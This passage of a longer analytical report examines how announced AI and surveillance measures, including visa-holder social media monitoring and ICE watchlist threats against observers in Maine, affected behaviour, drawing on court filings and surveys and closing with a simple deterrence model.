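The work seems to have needed many people. UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), from a separate lawsuit by the United Auto Workers and two other unions, quotes Hatch saying that a normal group of analysts "couldn't handle" it. ICE had pulled in staff who usually dealt with terrorism, cybercrime and trade. Software that could reliably read and judge thousands of accounts would have made much of this extra staffing unnecessary.

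AI therefore probably did not expose the people whose arrests made the news. They had protested or published under their own names, as the Iranian singer Parastoo Ahmadi had performed under hers. But the testimony does not rule out the use of AI elsewhere. It mostly concerned one team in early 2025, and that team may have used software to search for posts once it had a person's name. According to an NBC News report that the unions cite, a task force at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, was using data analytics tools on the social media histories of 1.5 million foreign students in April 2025.

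### The software that agencies bought

Procurement records show that the government had several tools for monitoring social media. According to UAW, the State Department signed a $2.8 million contract in September 2025 for Dataminr, which monitors social media and news. It also had a contract for Babel X, a search tool whose maker advertises continuous monitoring of a person's online activity. ICE bought subscriptions worth $4.2 million to ONYX, which its maker says can track "shifts in sentiment and emotion" in someone's posts. ICE also has a five-year contract for software from Zignal Labs, which claims to analyse more than 8 billion posts a day.

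These records are good evidence that the government has the tools, but weak evidence that it has used them against student visa holders. The descriptions of what the tools can do come largely from advertising, and the unions allege only that the government is using "these or other similar" technologies.

Amnesty International (2025) reviewed procurement and privacy documents and concluded that Babel X and Palantir's ImmigrationOS, a case-management system for ICE, carried a high risk of being used for Catch and Revoke. Palantir replied that its product did not power the effort. Babel Street, the maker of Babel X, did not reply. The border agency says it uses Babel X to compile information on travellers who may need further screening, but the tool's use for Catch and Revoke has not been shown.

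Rubio declined in March 2025 to explain how officials identified people, "because obviously we're looking for more people". Seven months later, The Intercept's *Unions Sue to Stop AI Surveillance Powering Trump's "Catch and Revoke"* (2025) still called the exact tools a mystery.

The claim is plausible. In August 2025 the State Department said that all 55 million visa holders were subject to "continuous vetting". Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, whom the unions cite, called this impossible but argued that the threat alone chilled speech. Human readers certainly could not vet that many people, but language models can now sort posts in bulk. The government has also made it easier to match accounts to people by requiring many visa applicants to make their profiles public. The models may still sort the posts incorrectly.

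### The government's account of its vetting

In court, the government describes its vetting as much more limited. Clayton and Jude (2026), in *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, call the alleged surveillance programme "an assortment of statements and actions" by different agencies. They rely on a cable that Rubio sent to consular officers on 25 March 2025, which required a social media check for certain student and exchange applicants. They say a worrying post only gives an officer reason to ask about an applicant's credibility and purpose of travel. They also say that suspicion is not enough to revoke an existing visa, and that the officer needs specific information that makes the holder ineligible under immigration law.

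That safeguard binds only consular officers. The State Department's manual, which UAW quotes, allows the department itself to revoke a visa when it merely suspects that someone is ineligible. In another cable in June 2025, Rubio encouraged officers to consider refusing applicants over signs of "political activism", even where these might not make them ineligible on security grounds. He told officers to examine each applicant's whole online presence with "any appropriate search engines or other online resources", which seems to describe searches done by hand.

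US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides on green cards and work permits, has made the broadest threats. In April 2025 it warned online that "EVERYONE should be on notice" and that its social media vetting "never stops". It reported 12,502 individual social media checks for the fiscal year that ended that September. The government expects a newer rule on disclosing account names to apply to about 3.5 million people a year. The same number of checks would cover roughly one in 280 of them.

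The comparison is rough. USCIS did not extend its vetting to all applicants for discretionary benefits until August 2025, and the count excludes the State Department's checks and may also leave out automated screening. Still, based on the agency's figures, most applicants that year probably went unchecked.

Amnesty International relays reports that between 1,800 and 4,000 students had lost their visas by August 2025, but the scale of the revocations does not prove that software was reading opinions. Many students said they had never protested, and some had only had minor dealings with the police, such as a traffic ticket. A search of police records explains those cases better than a search of social media. But students can't easily tell which search led to a revocation, and someone who has heard about AI reviews may blame an old post.

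### What people stopped doing

In May 2024, before his re-election, Donald Trump told donors that he would throw student protesters out of the country, and that foreign students would behave "as soon as they hear that".

Several professors testified at the AAUP trial that they had changed their behavior. Megan Hyska, a philosopher at Northwestern University, cut back on protesting and did not publish an opinion piece she had drafted. Nadje Al-Ali, an anthropologist at Brown University, dropped a research project related to Palestine and withdrew from fellowships abroad. Bernhard Nickel, a philosopher at Harvard, stopped attending protests and cancelled foreign travel after learning of Öztürk's arrest. The witnesses described specific acts under oath, and the government could question them, though the associations had chosen witnesses who would help their case.

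The three unions surveyed their members for the other lawsuit, *UAW v. State Department*. They first asked whether members already knew that the government was monitoring noncitizens' social media for certain views. The survey ended there for members who did not know, and the results exclude them.

| Union | Respondents who knew of the monitoring | Changed their social media activity | Noncitizens who changed it |
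|---|---|---|---|
| United Auto Workers (UAW) | 770 | 471 (61%) | 217 of 257 (84%) |
| American Federation of Teachers | 1,008 | 332 (33%) | 43 of 54 (80%) |
| Communications Workers of America | 126 | 41 (33%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |

Of the 770 UAW members, 384 had held back from posting at least once and 122 had deleted an account. All but six of the 217 noncitizens who changed their behaviour said they feared the administration would target them personally.

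About half of the other UAW respondents also changed their behaviour, although most of them were presumably citizens, whom the government cannot deport. Many did so to protect someone else. Of the 453 members who acted out of fear for themselves or people they knew, 275 mentioned international students in their lives. The feared punishment in the condition p × s > b can therefore be one that falls on a friend, which extends the threat's effect well beyond the people directly threatened.

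Some members of the UAW and the teachers' union, especially citizens, reported instead that the monitoring had made them more active in their union. Many people in Budapest, who also risked comparatively little, reacted similarly to the Pride ban.

### How far to trust the survey

The headline percentages depend on who is counted. More than 1,000 UAW members answered, so the 471 who changed their behaviour were fewer than half of all respondents. For the teachers' union, the share falls from 33 to 20 per cent when members who had not heard of the monitoring are included.

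Respondents also chose to take part. The UAW has about 120,000 members in higher education, and those worried about surveillance had more reason to answer a survey about it, but the most frightened may have avoided a questionnaire about their political posts. One UAW member said that four people had anonymously raised concerns about joining the union. The survey therefore cannot show what share of foreign students censored themselves, but hundreds of people reported doing so.

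The unions wrote the survey questions and needed evidence of harm to win their case. Clayton and Jude object that the unions offered only combined results and short descriptions of anonymous members, with no proof that any particular member's speech was objectively chilled. Anonymity is hard to avoid when members fear deportation, but it prevents the government from questioning them. The survey also relied on what respondents remembered and how they explained it. Penney's Wikipedia study has its own difficulties, but it had traffic figures from before and after the Snowden disclosures.

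The survey is least informative about AI. Its definition of the monitoring lists the views that the government was looking for but does not mention AI, so members could have given the same answers if they had pictured human analysts doing the monitoring.

The arrests would have frightened people even without any software. Security camera footage of masked agents seizing Öztürk on a street circulated widely. Immigration judges later ended the deportation cases against her and Mohsen Mahdawi, a Columbia student whom agents arrested at his citizenship interview, but both had already been detained. Khalil's arrest came two days after the AI announcement, so it is almost impossible to separate the fear caused by the arrests from the fear caused by the announcement. Axios's first article also reported that students were starting to avoid protests because of Trump's executive orders.

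AI may still have added to the deterrent effect. The arrests showed that s, the harm from being caught, was severe, but the people arrested were fairly visible. A student with 40 followers could reasonably have thought that no analyst would ever read her posts. If she believes that software scans everyone's posts, her p, the perceived chance of being caught, goes up. Hatch's testimony, by contrast, should lower p for anyone who is not on Canary Mission.

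One UAW member's account fits this explanation, though it is only one account. The member, a student on an F-1 visa, had learned from the news about the monitoring and its reported use of AI. To keep a "fighting chance" of avoiding trouble, they removed their likes from Instagram posts and deleted posts about Palestine from a private Twitter account that did not use their real name. Few people would expect an official to look through old likes by hand.

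### The senators' suspicion about AI

In June 2025, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and five other members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, to examine the use of AI to review visa holders' social media. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2025), they argued that AI cannot reliably judge whether a post supports terrorism, and that this weakness "might actually be the reason the administration is using it". They wrote that invoking AI lends "a facade of objectivity" to an attempt to punish views that the administration dislikes.

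The trial gives the senators' argument only limited support. Named officials signed the memos against Khalil and Öztürk, and none of them is reported to have blamed a machine. The government's lawyers defend the vetting by citing limits on what officers may do, not the objectivity of software. The argument fits the original announcement better, because "AI-assisted reviews" sounds more impartial than working through a list from an activist website.

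Much of their case against the technology concerns software said to detect emotions or lies from faces and voices, which has little bearing on how well a current language model reads a post. Their historical evidence is stronger. In 2017, ICE sought software to predict from social media which visa applicants would commit crimes, and it concluded the next year that no existing product could do this, though that was before modern language models.

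Officials had no clear standard for the software to apply, a more basic problem that better models would not solve. John Armstrong, the senior official in the State Department's consular bureau, accepted at trial that statements critical of Israel could qualify someone for deportation. UAW also quotes him as saying that he could not remember "a concrete piece of guidance" on what counted as antisemitism. Without a definition of the forbidden opinions, no test can establish how accurately software finds them.

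This vagueness can aid deterrence, because people who do not know what is allowed may avoid the whole subject. One graduate worker did so, telling the communications union that "nothing" related to Palestine "feels safe to interact with" online.

The senators asked how many people the government had analysed automatically, what enforcement had followed, and how agencies had tested the tools. Answers would show much of what the AI did. However, the questions covered only DHS and the Department of Justice, not the State Department, whose officials had announced the AI reviews.

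### The two lawsuits

Judge William Young ruled for the professors on 30 September 2025, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In a passage the unions quote, he found that officials had set out to deport a few people to frighten others into silence. The government has relied on a 1952 law that lets it deport noncitizens whose presence could seriously harm foreign policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge finds Trump officials unlawfully targeted noncitizens for deportation over Gaza protests*.

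In January 2026 Young declared the policy unlawful. According to AAUP's *Landmark Ruling Blocks Ideological Deportation Policy Targeting Pro-Palestine Scholars*, he ordered the administration to stop arresting and deporting noncitizen members of the two associations over pro-Palestinian advocacy. The Rapid City Post's *Judge warns Trump administration from changing plaintiffs immigration status* (2026) describes a narrower remedy, which lets the academics return to court if the government changes their immigration status in retaliation. On either account, students outside the associations gain much less protection than members do.

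The case is now before a federal appeals court, which the associations have asked to uphold the ruling and block the policy permanently. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's case page, *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, the written arguments are complete but no date has been set for oral argument.

The unions' case is at an earlier stage, but it challenges the surveillance itself. On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss it, holding that the unions had standing, a sufficient stake in the dispute to sue. Femia (2026), one of the unions' lawyers, calls this their first major ruling in *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*. The ruling does not establish that the programme works as the unions allege, or that AI runs it. Hellerstein gave the government until 16 October to answer the complaint,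 according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, the unions can ask which tools the government has used and on whom.

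## United States: agents who threatened observers with a watchlist

In January 2026, immigration agents in Maine threatened to put residents who were filming them on a list of domestic terrorists. The agents made these threats in person and did not mention deportation. Foreign students, by contrast, learned about the AI visa reviews from the news.

ICE was carrying out what it called Operation Catch of the Day, and DHS had announced a list of 1,400 people to arrest. Some residents went out to watch and record the arrests. The federal appeals court for the region has called filming officers in public "a basic, vital, and well-established liberty", although officers may limit it when it interferes with their work. The threats could therefore scare people out of doing something lawful.

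### What the agents said

*Order on Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine, describes two encounters in detail. Judge John Woodcock took the facts largely from the women's sworn complaint and noted that videos confirm what happened.

On 21 January Elinor Hilton parked several rows away from an arrest outside a Home Depot in South Portland and began to record it. Two agents filmed her, one from about six inches away. Others told her to come no closer, and she obeyed. One agent then said that if she kept coming to "things like this" she would be on a domestic terrorist watchlist, and that agents would come to her house later that night. When another observer arrived, an agent pointed at him and told a colleague to take his picture for the watchlist.

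Two days later Colleen Fagan, a social worker, was recording agents at an apartment complex. One agent appeared to film her face, and another appeared to record her number plate. When she asked why, the second agent said "we have a nice little database" and told her she was now considered a domestic terrorist. OPB's *A new lawsuit alleges DHS illegally tracked and intimidated observers* (2026) reports that her video went viral, so the threat reached many people who had never met an ICE agent.

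There were other such encounters. The Maine Monitor spoke to five people whose faces or number plates agents had filmed, or whose homes agents had driven to, after they documented the operation.

In the earlier cases, people mostly had to guess whether the state would notice them. Hilton and Fagan knew it had, because the agents were standing in front of them. In the condition p × s > b, p was already high, and the threat mainly raised s, the harm they could expect. The agents did not say whether being on the list would mean trouble at airports, a visit from the police or nothing at all. The label was also frightening in itself that month. Two weeks before Hilton's encounter, an agent in Minneapolis had shot and killed a protester, Renee Good, and senior officials then accused her of domestic terrorism, according to Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and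 Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026).

### The apps that agents carry

ICE has tools that could do much of what the agents described. Woodcock's order lists these tools as the women's complaint presented them. In May 2025, ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) began using Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app for smartphones. An agent photographs a face, and the app compares it with about 200 million images from several government databases. DHS keeps every photograph for fifteen years, with the location where the agent took it.

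A second app, Mobile Companion, which ICE began using in November 2025, does similar work with number plates. An agent who scans a plate can see where cameras have recorded the car before and how it usually travels. The app also uses commercial data brokers to provide details such as phone numbers, addresses, associates and social media activity. Agents can build watchlists of plates and receive an alert whenever a national camera network records a listed car. An agent in a car park could therefore use his phone to add an observer's car to a vehicle watchlist, which is different from a terrorist watchlist.

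Number plates were probably a more dependable way to find observers than face recognition. If errors grow in proportion to the number of images searched, the leading system in NIST's mugshot tests would return a false match in about four of every ten searches of 200 million images. It would be less accurate with snapshots taken outdoors. A plate identifies the registered owner, although, as Iranian drivers found, the owner may not be the person driving.

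Nobody has shown that the agents ran either woman's details through these apps. Fagan thought they were recording or scanning her face, but scanning a face with a phone looks much like filming it. Her lawyers conceded in March that they did not know what the agents had done with the images, or even whether the phones belonged to the government.

### The government's defence: "empty threats"

Hilton and Fagan sued on 23 February. Their case changed from *Hilton v. Noem* to *Hilton v. Mullin* when Markwayne Mullin replaced Kristi Noem as homeland security secretary. They asked for an emergency temporary restraining order to stop agents from collecting their data, putting them on a list or threatening to do so.

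The government called the agents' statements "empty threats" that went against department policy. Officials from ICE and its investigative branch, Homeland Security Investigations, swore that they had searched their databases and found neither woman. They added that neither was under investigation over the encounters. Some pictures were still on the agents' phones, partly because the lawsuit obliged the government to preserve them.

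Officials made broader denials outside court than the government's lawyers made in court. Todd Lyons, then the acting director of ICE, told Congress in February that "there is no database for protesters". DHS has repeatedly told reporters that it runs no database of "domestic terrorists" (Joffe-Block, 2026, *ICE denies having a protester database*). The lawyers said only that Hilton and Fagan were not in a database of protesters and observers, and Woodcock noted that they had been "careful not to affirmatively assert" that none existed.

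The sworn search also had gaps. The women's lawyers objected that officials had checked only some databases. According to the complaint, Mobile Fortify sends its photographs to CBP's Automated Targeting System, so a search of ICE's own files might miss them. A complete denial would have been hard to prove anyway, because such a large department keeps records in many systems.

Calling the threats empty helped the department legally, because if a few agents had invented the watchlist, there was no policy for a court to forbid. The department could correct the agents with a reminder, which it told Woodcock it had already sent. Mother Jones (2026) described the administration as "scrambling to cover its tracks" after reviewing legal filings and emails.

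### When fear of surveillance counts as an injury

American courts will hear a case only from someone with standing, and the Supreme Court has made standing difficult to establish for people who fear surveillance. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) it considered an Army programme that gathered information on civilians' political activity, much of it from news reports and public meetings. The plaintiffs said the programme's existence discouraged them from speaking, though the Army had not ordered them to do anything or punished them. The Court rejected their case by five votes to four, holding that a subjective chill could not substitute for a specific present harm or the threat of a specific future one.

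*Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) made it harder to sue over future harm. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They thought it would probably pick up their own calls to foreign contacts, and some had paid to travel so they could talk in person. The Court, again by five votes to four, ruled that future harm had to be "certainly impending" and that theirs was speculative. It also ruled that they could not create an injury by spending money to avoid that speculative harm. Snowden's disclosures began a little over three months later.

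Unlike the people in those two cases, Hilton and Fagan had been spoken to directly by officials, on video, so their fear was based on more than reading about a programme. But they wanted an order about future conduct, and a past threat is not enough for that. Woodcock relied on *Clapper* but did not cite *Laird*. He also relied on a 1983 ruling about police chokeholds, which requires someone whom officers have already wronged to show that it is likely to happen again.

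Woodcock could not find that likelihood on the evidence he had in March. ICE had disowned the agents' conduct, reminded its staff of the policy and said it was considering discipline. At the hearing, the women's lawyer said that his clients had passed up chances to observe, but he had submitted no evidence of this.

The women also alleged that DHS leaders had an informal policy of chilling protest by collecting observers' data "or by threatening to do so". A policy of threatening people could exist even without a database. Woodcock thought it mattered a great deal whether such a policy existed, because training and discipline may be enough for a few disobedient agents, while a policy of suppression would require much more from a court. But he had sworn accounts from only two observers. In a Los Angeles case where a judge did infer an informal policy, nearly 50 journalists, observers and protesters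 had given evidence.

Woodcock refused the emergency order on 23 March 2026, but stressed that the lawsuit raised serious constitutional issues and that later evidence might change his assessment. He also thought the proposed order was too broad and vague. It would have protected only Hilton and Fagan, so agents would have had to recognise them to comply, and their lawyers had not explained how agents were supposed to do that.

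### Whether it matters that a threat is false

A claim about record-keeping depends heavily on whether the database exists. If it does not, the government has no file to delete, and a court has nothing to order the government to undo, even if a person has stopped filming. The government used this reasoning when it argued that Hilton and Fagan faced no irreparable harm because it had not entered their details in a database.

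Whether a watchlist exists should matter much less for a claim about the threat itself, because an agent who lies about a watchlist to stop someone filming has still tried to stop her. Protect Democracy's *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* (2026), a case page from the organisation that represents the women, lists separate claims that the "domestic terrorist" label and the threat to visit Hilton's home were unlawful retaliation for protected speech. Jacob Gaba of FIRE, a free-speech group suing for records of any such database, told the Bangor Daily News that the threats could deter people whether or not one exists.

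The government replied that Hilton and Fagan were unlikely to hear such statements again and that, if they did, the statements would not create an "objectively reasonable" chill. This argument has some merit, because a listener who knows that a threat is empty has less reason to fear it. But neither woman could have known in January whether the threat was empty. By March, some officials had said that there was a list and others had said that the two women were not on it, and the women could not check either statement.

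These rules can make a bluff safer for a government than a real database. A government that keeps files on protesters risks having to disclose and delete them. If its agents only pretend to keep files, it can deny in court that the files exist, and people who saw the viral video may never hear the denial. This advantage is limited because a public threat leaves evidence. Hilton could play the judge a recording, while the plaintiffs in *Clapper* could not show that anyone had listened to them.

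### The ICE director's letter

A month after the ruling, Lyons gave Congress a more complicated answer than his denial in February. Maxwell Frost, a Democratic congressman, and 11 colleagues had asked DHS what it collected on protesters. In his reply of 21 April, which Joffe-Block was the first journalist to report, Lyons again denied that any database of citizens protesting against ICE existed. But he also said that ICE had collected biographic and biometric information at protests involving alleged crimes, and that whatever agents collect from someone they encounter but do not arrest or detain "is treated as an official government record".

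The letter denied only that DHS kept a "separate, standalone database" of such people. Scarlet Kim, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), pointed out that this does not rule out keeping the same information in existing systems. She is suing the government on behalf of observers in other cities, but her reading follows from the wording. It makes little difference to someone whose name comes up in an officer's search whether the record is in a separate database.

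Lyons limited the admission to people whom ICE reasonably suspects of involvement in crimes, or whose information bears on the safety of officers and buildings. Those limits would exclude a peaceful observer if officials defined crimes and safety threats as the courts do, but they have not always done so. Noem said in July 2025 that videotaping agents during operations was violence, and other DHS officials have described posting such videos as "doxxing", which means publishing private details to expose someone to harassment. An agent who takes that view could treat Fagan's filming as a threat to officer safety.

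Other evidence suggested that collecting such data went beyond the habits of a few agents. CNN reported that in a January memo, a DHS official told some agents in Minneapolis to gather images, identification and number plates of protesters and "agitators". In June, Mullin told Congress that his department had used facial recognition on people outside Delaney Hall, a detention centre in New Jersey where protesters had clashed with agents. He promised to find and arrest anyone who assaulted officers, including verbally.

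### Xenia Pantos and the telephone call

On 20 January Xenia Pantos, a children's occupational therapist who uses they/them pronouns, was driving to work when they saw masked agents in the road. Pantos stopped for a few minutes to watch from at least ten feet away and did not speak to anyone. Pantos noticed an agent photographing another observer's number plate but did not hear any threat at the scene.

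The car belonged to Pantos's spouse, Carly Williams. Hours later, Williams got a call from a blocked number. The caller said he was from DHS and asked whether anyone else drove her car and whether she knew that her spouse had stopped at an incident that morning. According to Williams, the caller said Pantos should not do it again, because people who did "that type of thing" were being added to a domestic terrorist watchlist.

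Pantos told Joffe-Block that they then felt too scared to observe ICE again. They feared for their family's safety and thought that being a queer couple added to the risk. A call like this is more convincing than a remark in a car park because it showed that an agent had linked a car to a name and a phone number within hours. The letters to Austrian households had similarly shown that the authority knew their addresses, and neither the call nor the letters required facial recognition.

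In March the couple drove to Quebec for their anniversary in Pantos's car. On their return, a border officer took them aside for questioning and kept their phones and keys for about an hour. One of his first questions was whether Williams had the registration for her car, which was parked at home. He then asked her to describe it and recite its number plate, while apparently checking her answers against a screen. The couple concluded that the government had kept a record of the January encounter, which seems the most likely reason for an officer to ask about a car they weren't driving.

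### What the lawyers found

Pantos and Williams joined the lawsuit in April, and both sides then exchanged a limited amount of evidence. In their motion of 2 October 2026, the observers' lawyers wrote that the threats "were not empty". An agent whom Protect Democracy identifies as J.C. had telephoned Williams and classified her in an investigative database. The public version of the motion blacks out the classification. The lawyers say this record caused the stop at the border.

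The same agent allegedly tried and failed to create a record for Hilton, but did create records for other observers at the scene, describing them as "professional protestors". If so, the officials who swore in March that Hilton was not in their databases may have been correct. The threat against her would have failed because the agent could not carry it out, while similar threats against other people would have been real.

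The records were in Investigative Case Management, a system built by the software company Palantir. The ACLU describes it as the backbone of DHS's immigration enforcement within the country. Williams also had a record in TECS, which border officers use for screening. Neither system is a watchlist of domestic terrorists, so the department's denial that it runs such a database could be literally true. *ICE is reportedly using a Palantir database to compile dossiers on protestors* (Chen, 2026) covered the filing. DHS called the lawsuit baseless and repeated its denial, according to *ICE могли збирати досьє на протестувальників у базі Palantir* (InternetUA, 2026).

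The motion also disputes the claim that the agents acted on their own. When one team reported that it was leading observers somewhere, the operation's command centre replied "Take em home". The official DHS chose to testify on its behalf said that agents could lead observers to their homes, and that threatening someone with a domestic terrorist designation could be an appropriate technique. That contradicts what the government told Woodcock in March. According to the motion, DHS had not disciplined anyone.

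The motion gives one side's account, and the government's lawyers may dispute how it presents the testimony. The evidence covers agents from only two of the 24 ICE teams in Maine, so it cannot show how common such records are. But the motion quotes messages and sworn testimony, which makes it much stronger than the two affidavits Woodcock had in March. None of the public evidence suggests that AI chose whom to record. An agent decided to open a file on Williams, and the software made it easy to find her and to pass the file on to the border.

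The observers have asked for a longer-lasting order that would cover Williams's records, bar the threats and stop agents from leading observers to their homes. The government has asked Woodcock to dismiss the case. As of late November 2026, Protect Democracy listed no decision on either request. Much of the evidence is sealed, and on 23 October the Portland Press Herald asked the court to unseal it. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Portland Press Herald fights for transparency in lawsuit challenging federal immigration surveillance* (2026) explains that the government's reasons for secrecy are also largely hidden from the public.

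### Who stopped observing

Pantos and Williams have stopped observing, according to the October motion, while Hilton and Fagan have cut back or taken precautions. Like the union members in the visa case, all four need to show harm to win, but Pantos had told a journalist about giving up observation months before the motion. The telephone call seems to have deterred observers more than the threats on the street did, though four people are too few to establish a pattern.

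The intimidation of Hilton continued after the government had disowned it. According to the motion, in June 2026 an agent led her to the address on her driving licence and stopped conspicuously in front of the house. By then she had good reason to doubt that the reminder to agents had solved the problem.

*ICE watchers stand guard all day, every day outside Scarborough facility* (Cloteaux, 2026) reports that other people in Maine were still observing an ICE building near Portland in October, nine months after the video of the "nice little database" had spread. Nobody has measured how many would have been there without the threats. They were also watching a fixed site as a group, unlike Pantos, who had stopped alone on the way to work.

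## When an announcement changes behaviour and when it fails

Xenia Pantos stopped watching immigration agents after one phone call, while a record crowd in Budapest marched past cameras that technicians had installed for the event. The five cases compare as follows.

| Case | Claim | Known capability | Known use | Visible punishment | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: publicised cameras | AI can recognise anyone and spot trouble early | Good at matching clear photographs, unproven at predicting dissent | Facial recognition by many police forces; red health codes for bank protesters | Jaywalkers named on a screen, travel blocked, some protesters detained later | Less unrest where police had bought the software, but mass protests in November 2022 |
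| Iran: headscarves | Smart cameras will identify unveiled women | Number plates and informers in 2023, phone tracking as well by 2025 | Warning texts, first to car owners and later to pedestrians | Seized cars, closed cafés and a few harsh sentences, but nothing worse than a text for many women | Open and lasting defiance |
| Hungary: Budapest Pride | Facial recognition will find people at a banned march | A working system that returns five candidates per picture, capacity unknown | Unconfirmed | No fines for marchers, charges against organisers | About 100,000 marchers on the lowest count, against a previous record of 35,000 |
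| United States: visa holders | AI will review their social media | Several monitoring tools, accuracy unknown | Analysts found the best-known targets; the role of AI is unclear | Arrests, detention and cancelled visas | 217 of 257 noncitizens in one union's survey changed their social media activity |
| United States: observers in Maine | People who film agents will go on a terrorist watchlist | Apps for faces and number plates, an investigative database | Records on one observer's spouse and others, according to the observers' lawyers | A telephone call, a border stop, agents leading an observer to her home | Two plaintiffs stopped observing and two cut back or took precautions; other people carried on |

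Whether the claim is true explains little of this variation. Hungary had a working system and a law that let police use it, yet more people came than ever before. The public still does not know what software, if any, scanned visa holders' posts, but hundreds of people who had heard about the monitoring changed what they did online.

Whether people had seen punishment fits the responses better. The visa holders had seen arrests, while the Budapest marchers had seen no fines. But the cases differ in several other ways. The marchers and the Iranian women had a cause they cared about and many people acting with them, whereas a student deciding whether to post usually decides alone. The responses are also hard to compare, because one was measured by a headcount, another comes from a survey that people chose to answer, and a third concerns four plaintiffs.

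### A model of belief and learning

An example with invented numbers can separate some of these influences. Suppose a government announces that software will identify anyone who commits a certain forbidden act, for which the fine is 500. A woman values the act at 50. She thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the claim is true. If it is true, police will catch half of the people who act. If it is false, ordinary policing will still catch 2 per cent. Her perceived probability of detection is therefore

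p = (0.4 × 0.5) + (0.6 × 0.02) = 0.212

or about 21 per cent. The fine she expects is 0.212 × 500 = 106, which is more than 50, so she refrains. She does this even though she thinks the claim is probably false. She would act only if her belief in it fell below one in six, because p would then be under 10 per cent.

Suppose she sees someone else commit the act and go unpunished. This would happen 50 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 98 per cent if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, she should multiply the odds that the claim is true by 0.5/0.98, which roughly halves them. Seeing a punishment would multiply the odds by 25, because a punishment is 25 times as likely if the claim is true (0.5/0.02).

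| What she has seen | Belief that the claim is true | p | Expected fine | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 21% | 106 | Refrains |
| One unpunished act | 25% | 14% | 71 | Refrains |
| Two unpunished acts | 15% | 9% | 45 | Acts |
| Two unpunished acts, then a punishment | 81% | 41% | 205 | Refrains |

After that punishment, she would need to see five more unpunished acts before she acted again.

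If everyone in her town has the same beliefs and values the act at 50, nobody acts. Nobody then sees an act go unpunished, so the 40 per cent belief can last for years whether or not the software exists. But someone who values the act at 150 goes ahead despite an expected fine of 106, and her neighbours learn from what happens to her. Iran had many such women before its police chief announced the cameras in April 2023. Anyone who went outdoors could see these women, so people were likely to find out quickly if the claim was false or exaggerated.

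Social media users learn more slowly. A student who posts about Gaza and hears nothing cannot conclude that nobody read the post, because an official may find it when she next applies for a visa. Suppose half of all punishments arrive more than a year after the act. An act that has gone unpunished so far then lowers the odds by less, multiplying them by 0.75/0.99, and the woman in the example would have to see five such acts before she acted, instead of two. She may not see even five, because people who fear deportation have little reason to tell others which of their posts went unnoticed.

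Real people probably respond less to evidence than the model implies. A review of deterrence research by the consultancy NSI (2024) describes the link between perceived risk and crime as usually weak. In one study it cites, differences in perceived risk explained about 5 per cent of the variation in drug use. Drug use may be unusually hard to deter, but the Uruguayan firms in the audit trial also paid little attention to the odds they read.

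Beliefs about the risk of arrest also change with time. *Recency and decay effects in sanction risk updating* (2026) used two long-running American surveys and found that people who were arrested raised their estimate of the chance of being arrested again, but that this effect shrank as time passed. In the model, by contrast, a punishment keeps its full effect on beliefs until new evidence arrives. The survey respondents had been arrested themselves, and people who only read about an arrest may forget it sooner. A government that deters people by punishing a few as examples would therefore have to keep punishing people.

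### Safety in numbers

At a march, unlike in the example so far, each person's risk depends on how many others take part, because police and courts can process only so many cases. Suppose software identifies everyone present, but officials can issue only 5,000 fines. If 10,000 people march, each faces a 50 per cent risk and an expected fine of 250. If 200,000 march, the risk falls to 2.5 per cent and the expected fine to 12.50.

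Someone who values marching at 50 should go if she expects more than 50,000 people and stay at home if she expects fewer. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. If everybody expects a small march, they all stay at home, and the empty street seems to confirm their judgement. If everybody expects a huge march, they all go, and nearly all of them escape a fine. An announcement that nobody believes can therefore still empty a street if it makes everybody expect a small march.

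Chinese students seem to have reasoned this way in an experiment reported in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (Xu, 2023). More than 500 students at two universities read about digital surveillance, surveillance by people or no surveillance in connection with a campus issue. Both kinds of surveillance made students less willing to protest and lowered their estimates of how many others would join in. Xu's statistical analysis suggests that the lower estimates partly explain why students were less willing. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the other findings, because Xu could randomly assign the scenarios but not the students' beliefs about each other.

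A field experiment in Hong Kong found the reverse. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Are Protests Games of Strategic Complements or Substitutes*, asked over 1,200 university students whether they planned to join the annual democracy march on 1 July and how many of their classmates they thought would go. The day before the march, the researchers told a random group how many classmates planned to go. Students who learned they had guessed too low became less likely to march, and those who had guessed too high became more likely to.

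A student who hears that many others are going to the march may decide that she isn't needed. In the example, a larger crowd lowers her risk but also lowers b, the benefit of her own attendance. Hong Kong still protected the right to assemble then, so marchers faced little risk that a larger crowd could reduce. Cantoni and colleagues also caution that they studied an early-stage movement led by a committed core, which may work differently from a mass movement. Safety in numbers should matter most where people expect punishment, as they did in Budapest.

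Facial recognition may reduce the protection a crowd gives. Privacy International's *Facial recognition changes power balance of protests* cites reports that Moscow police have used the technology to arrest people who might be on their way to a protest, and that protesters elsewhere have been targeted later at home. Police who keep their footage can take longer than a day to deal with a crowd. If officials in the example can issue 5,000 fines a month for a year, they can reach 60,000 of the 200,000 marchers. The risk is then 30 per cent and the expected fine is 150, so the woman stays at home.

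AI could also raise the number of cases officials can handle in a month. Under Hungary's procedure, an officer had to choose among five candidates for each picture. Software that made the choice and sent the fine would remove most of that work, though it would also fine some people who were not there. A government that wants to frighten a large crowd would therefore do better to show that it can process 100,000 cases than that it can recognise a face.

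### Discontent that the ruler cannot see

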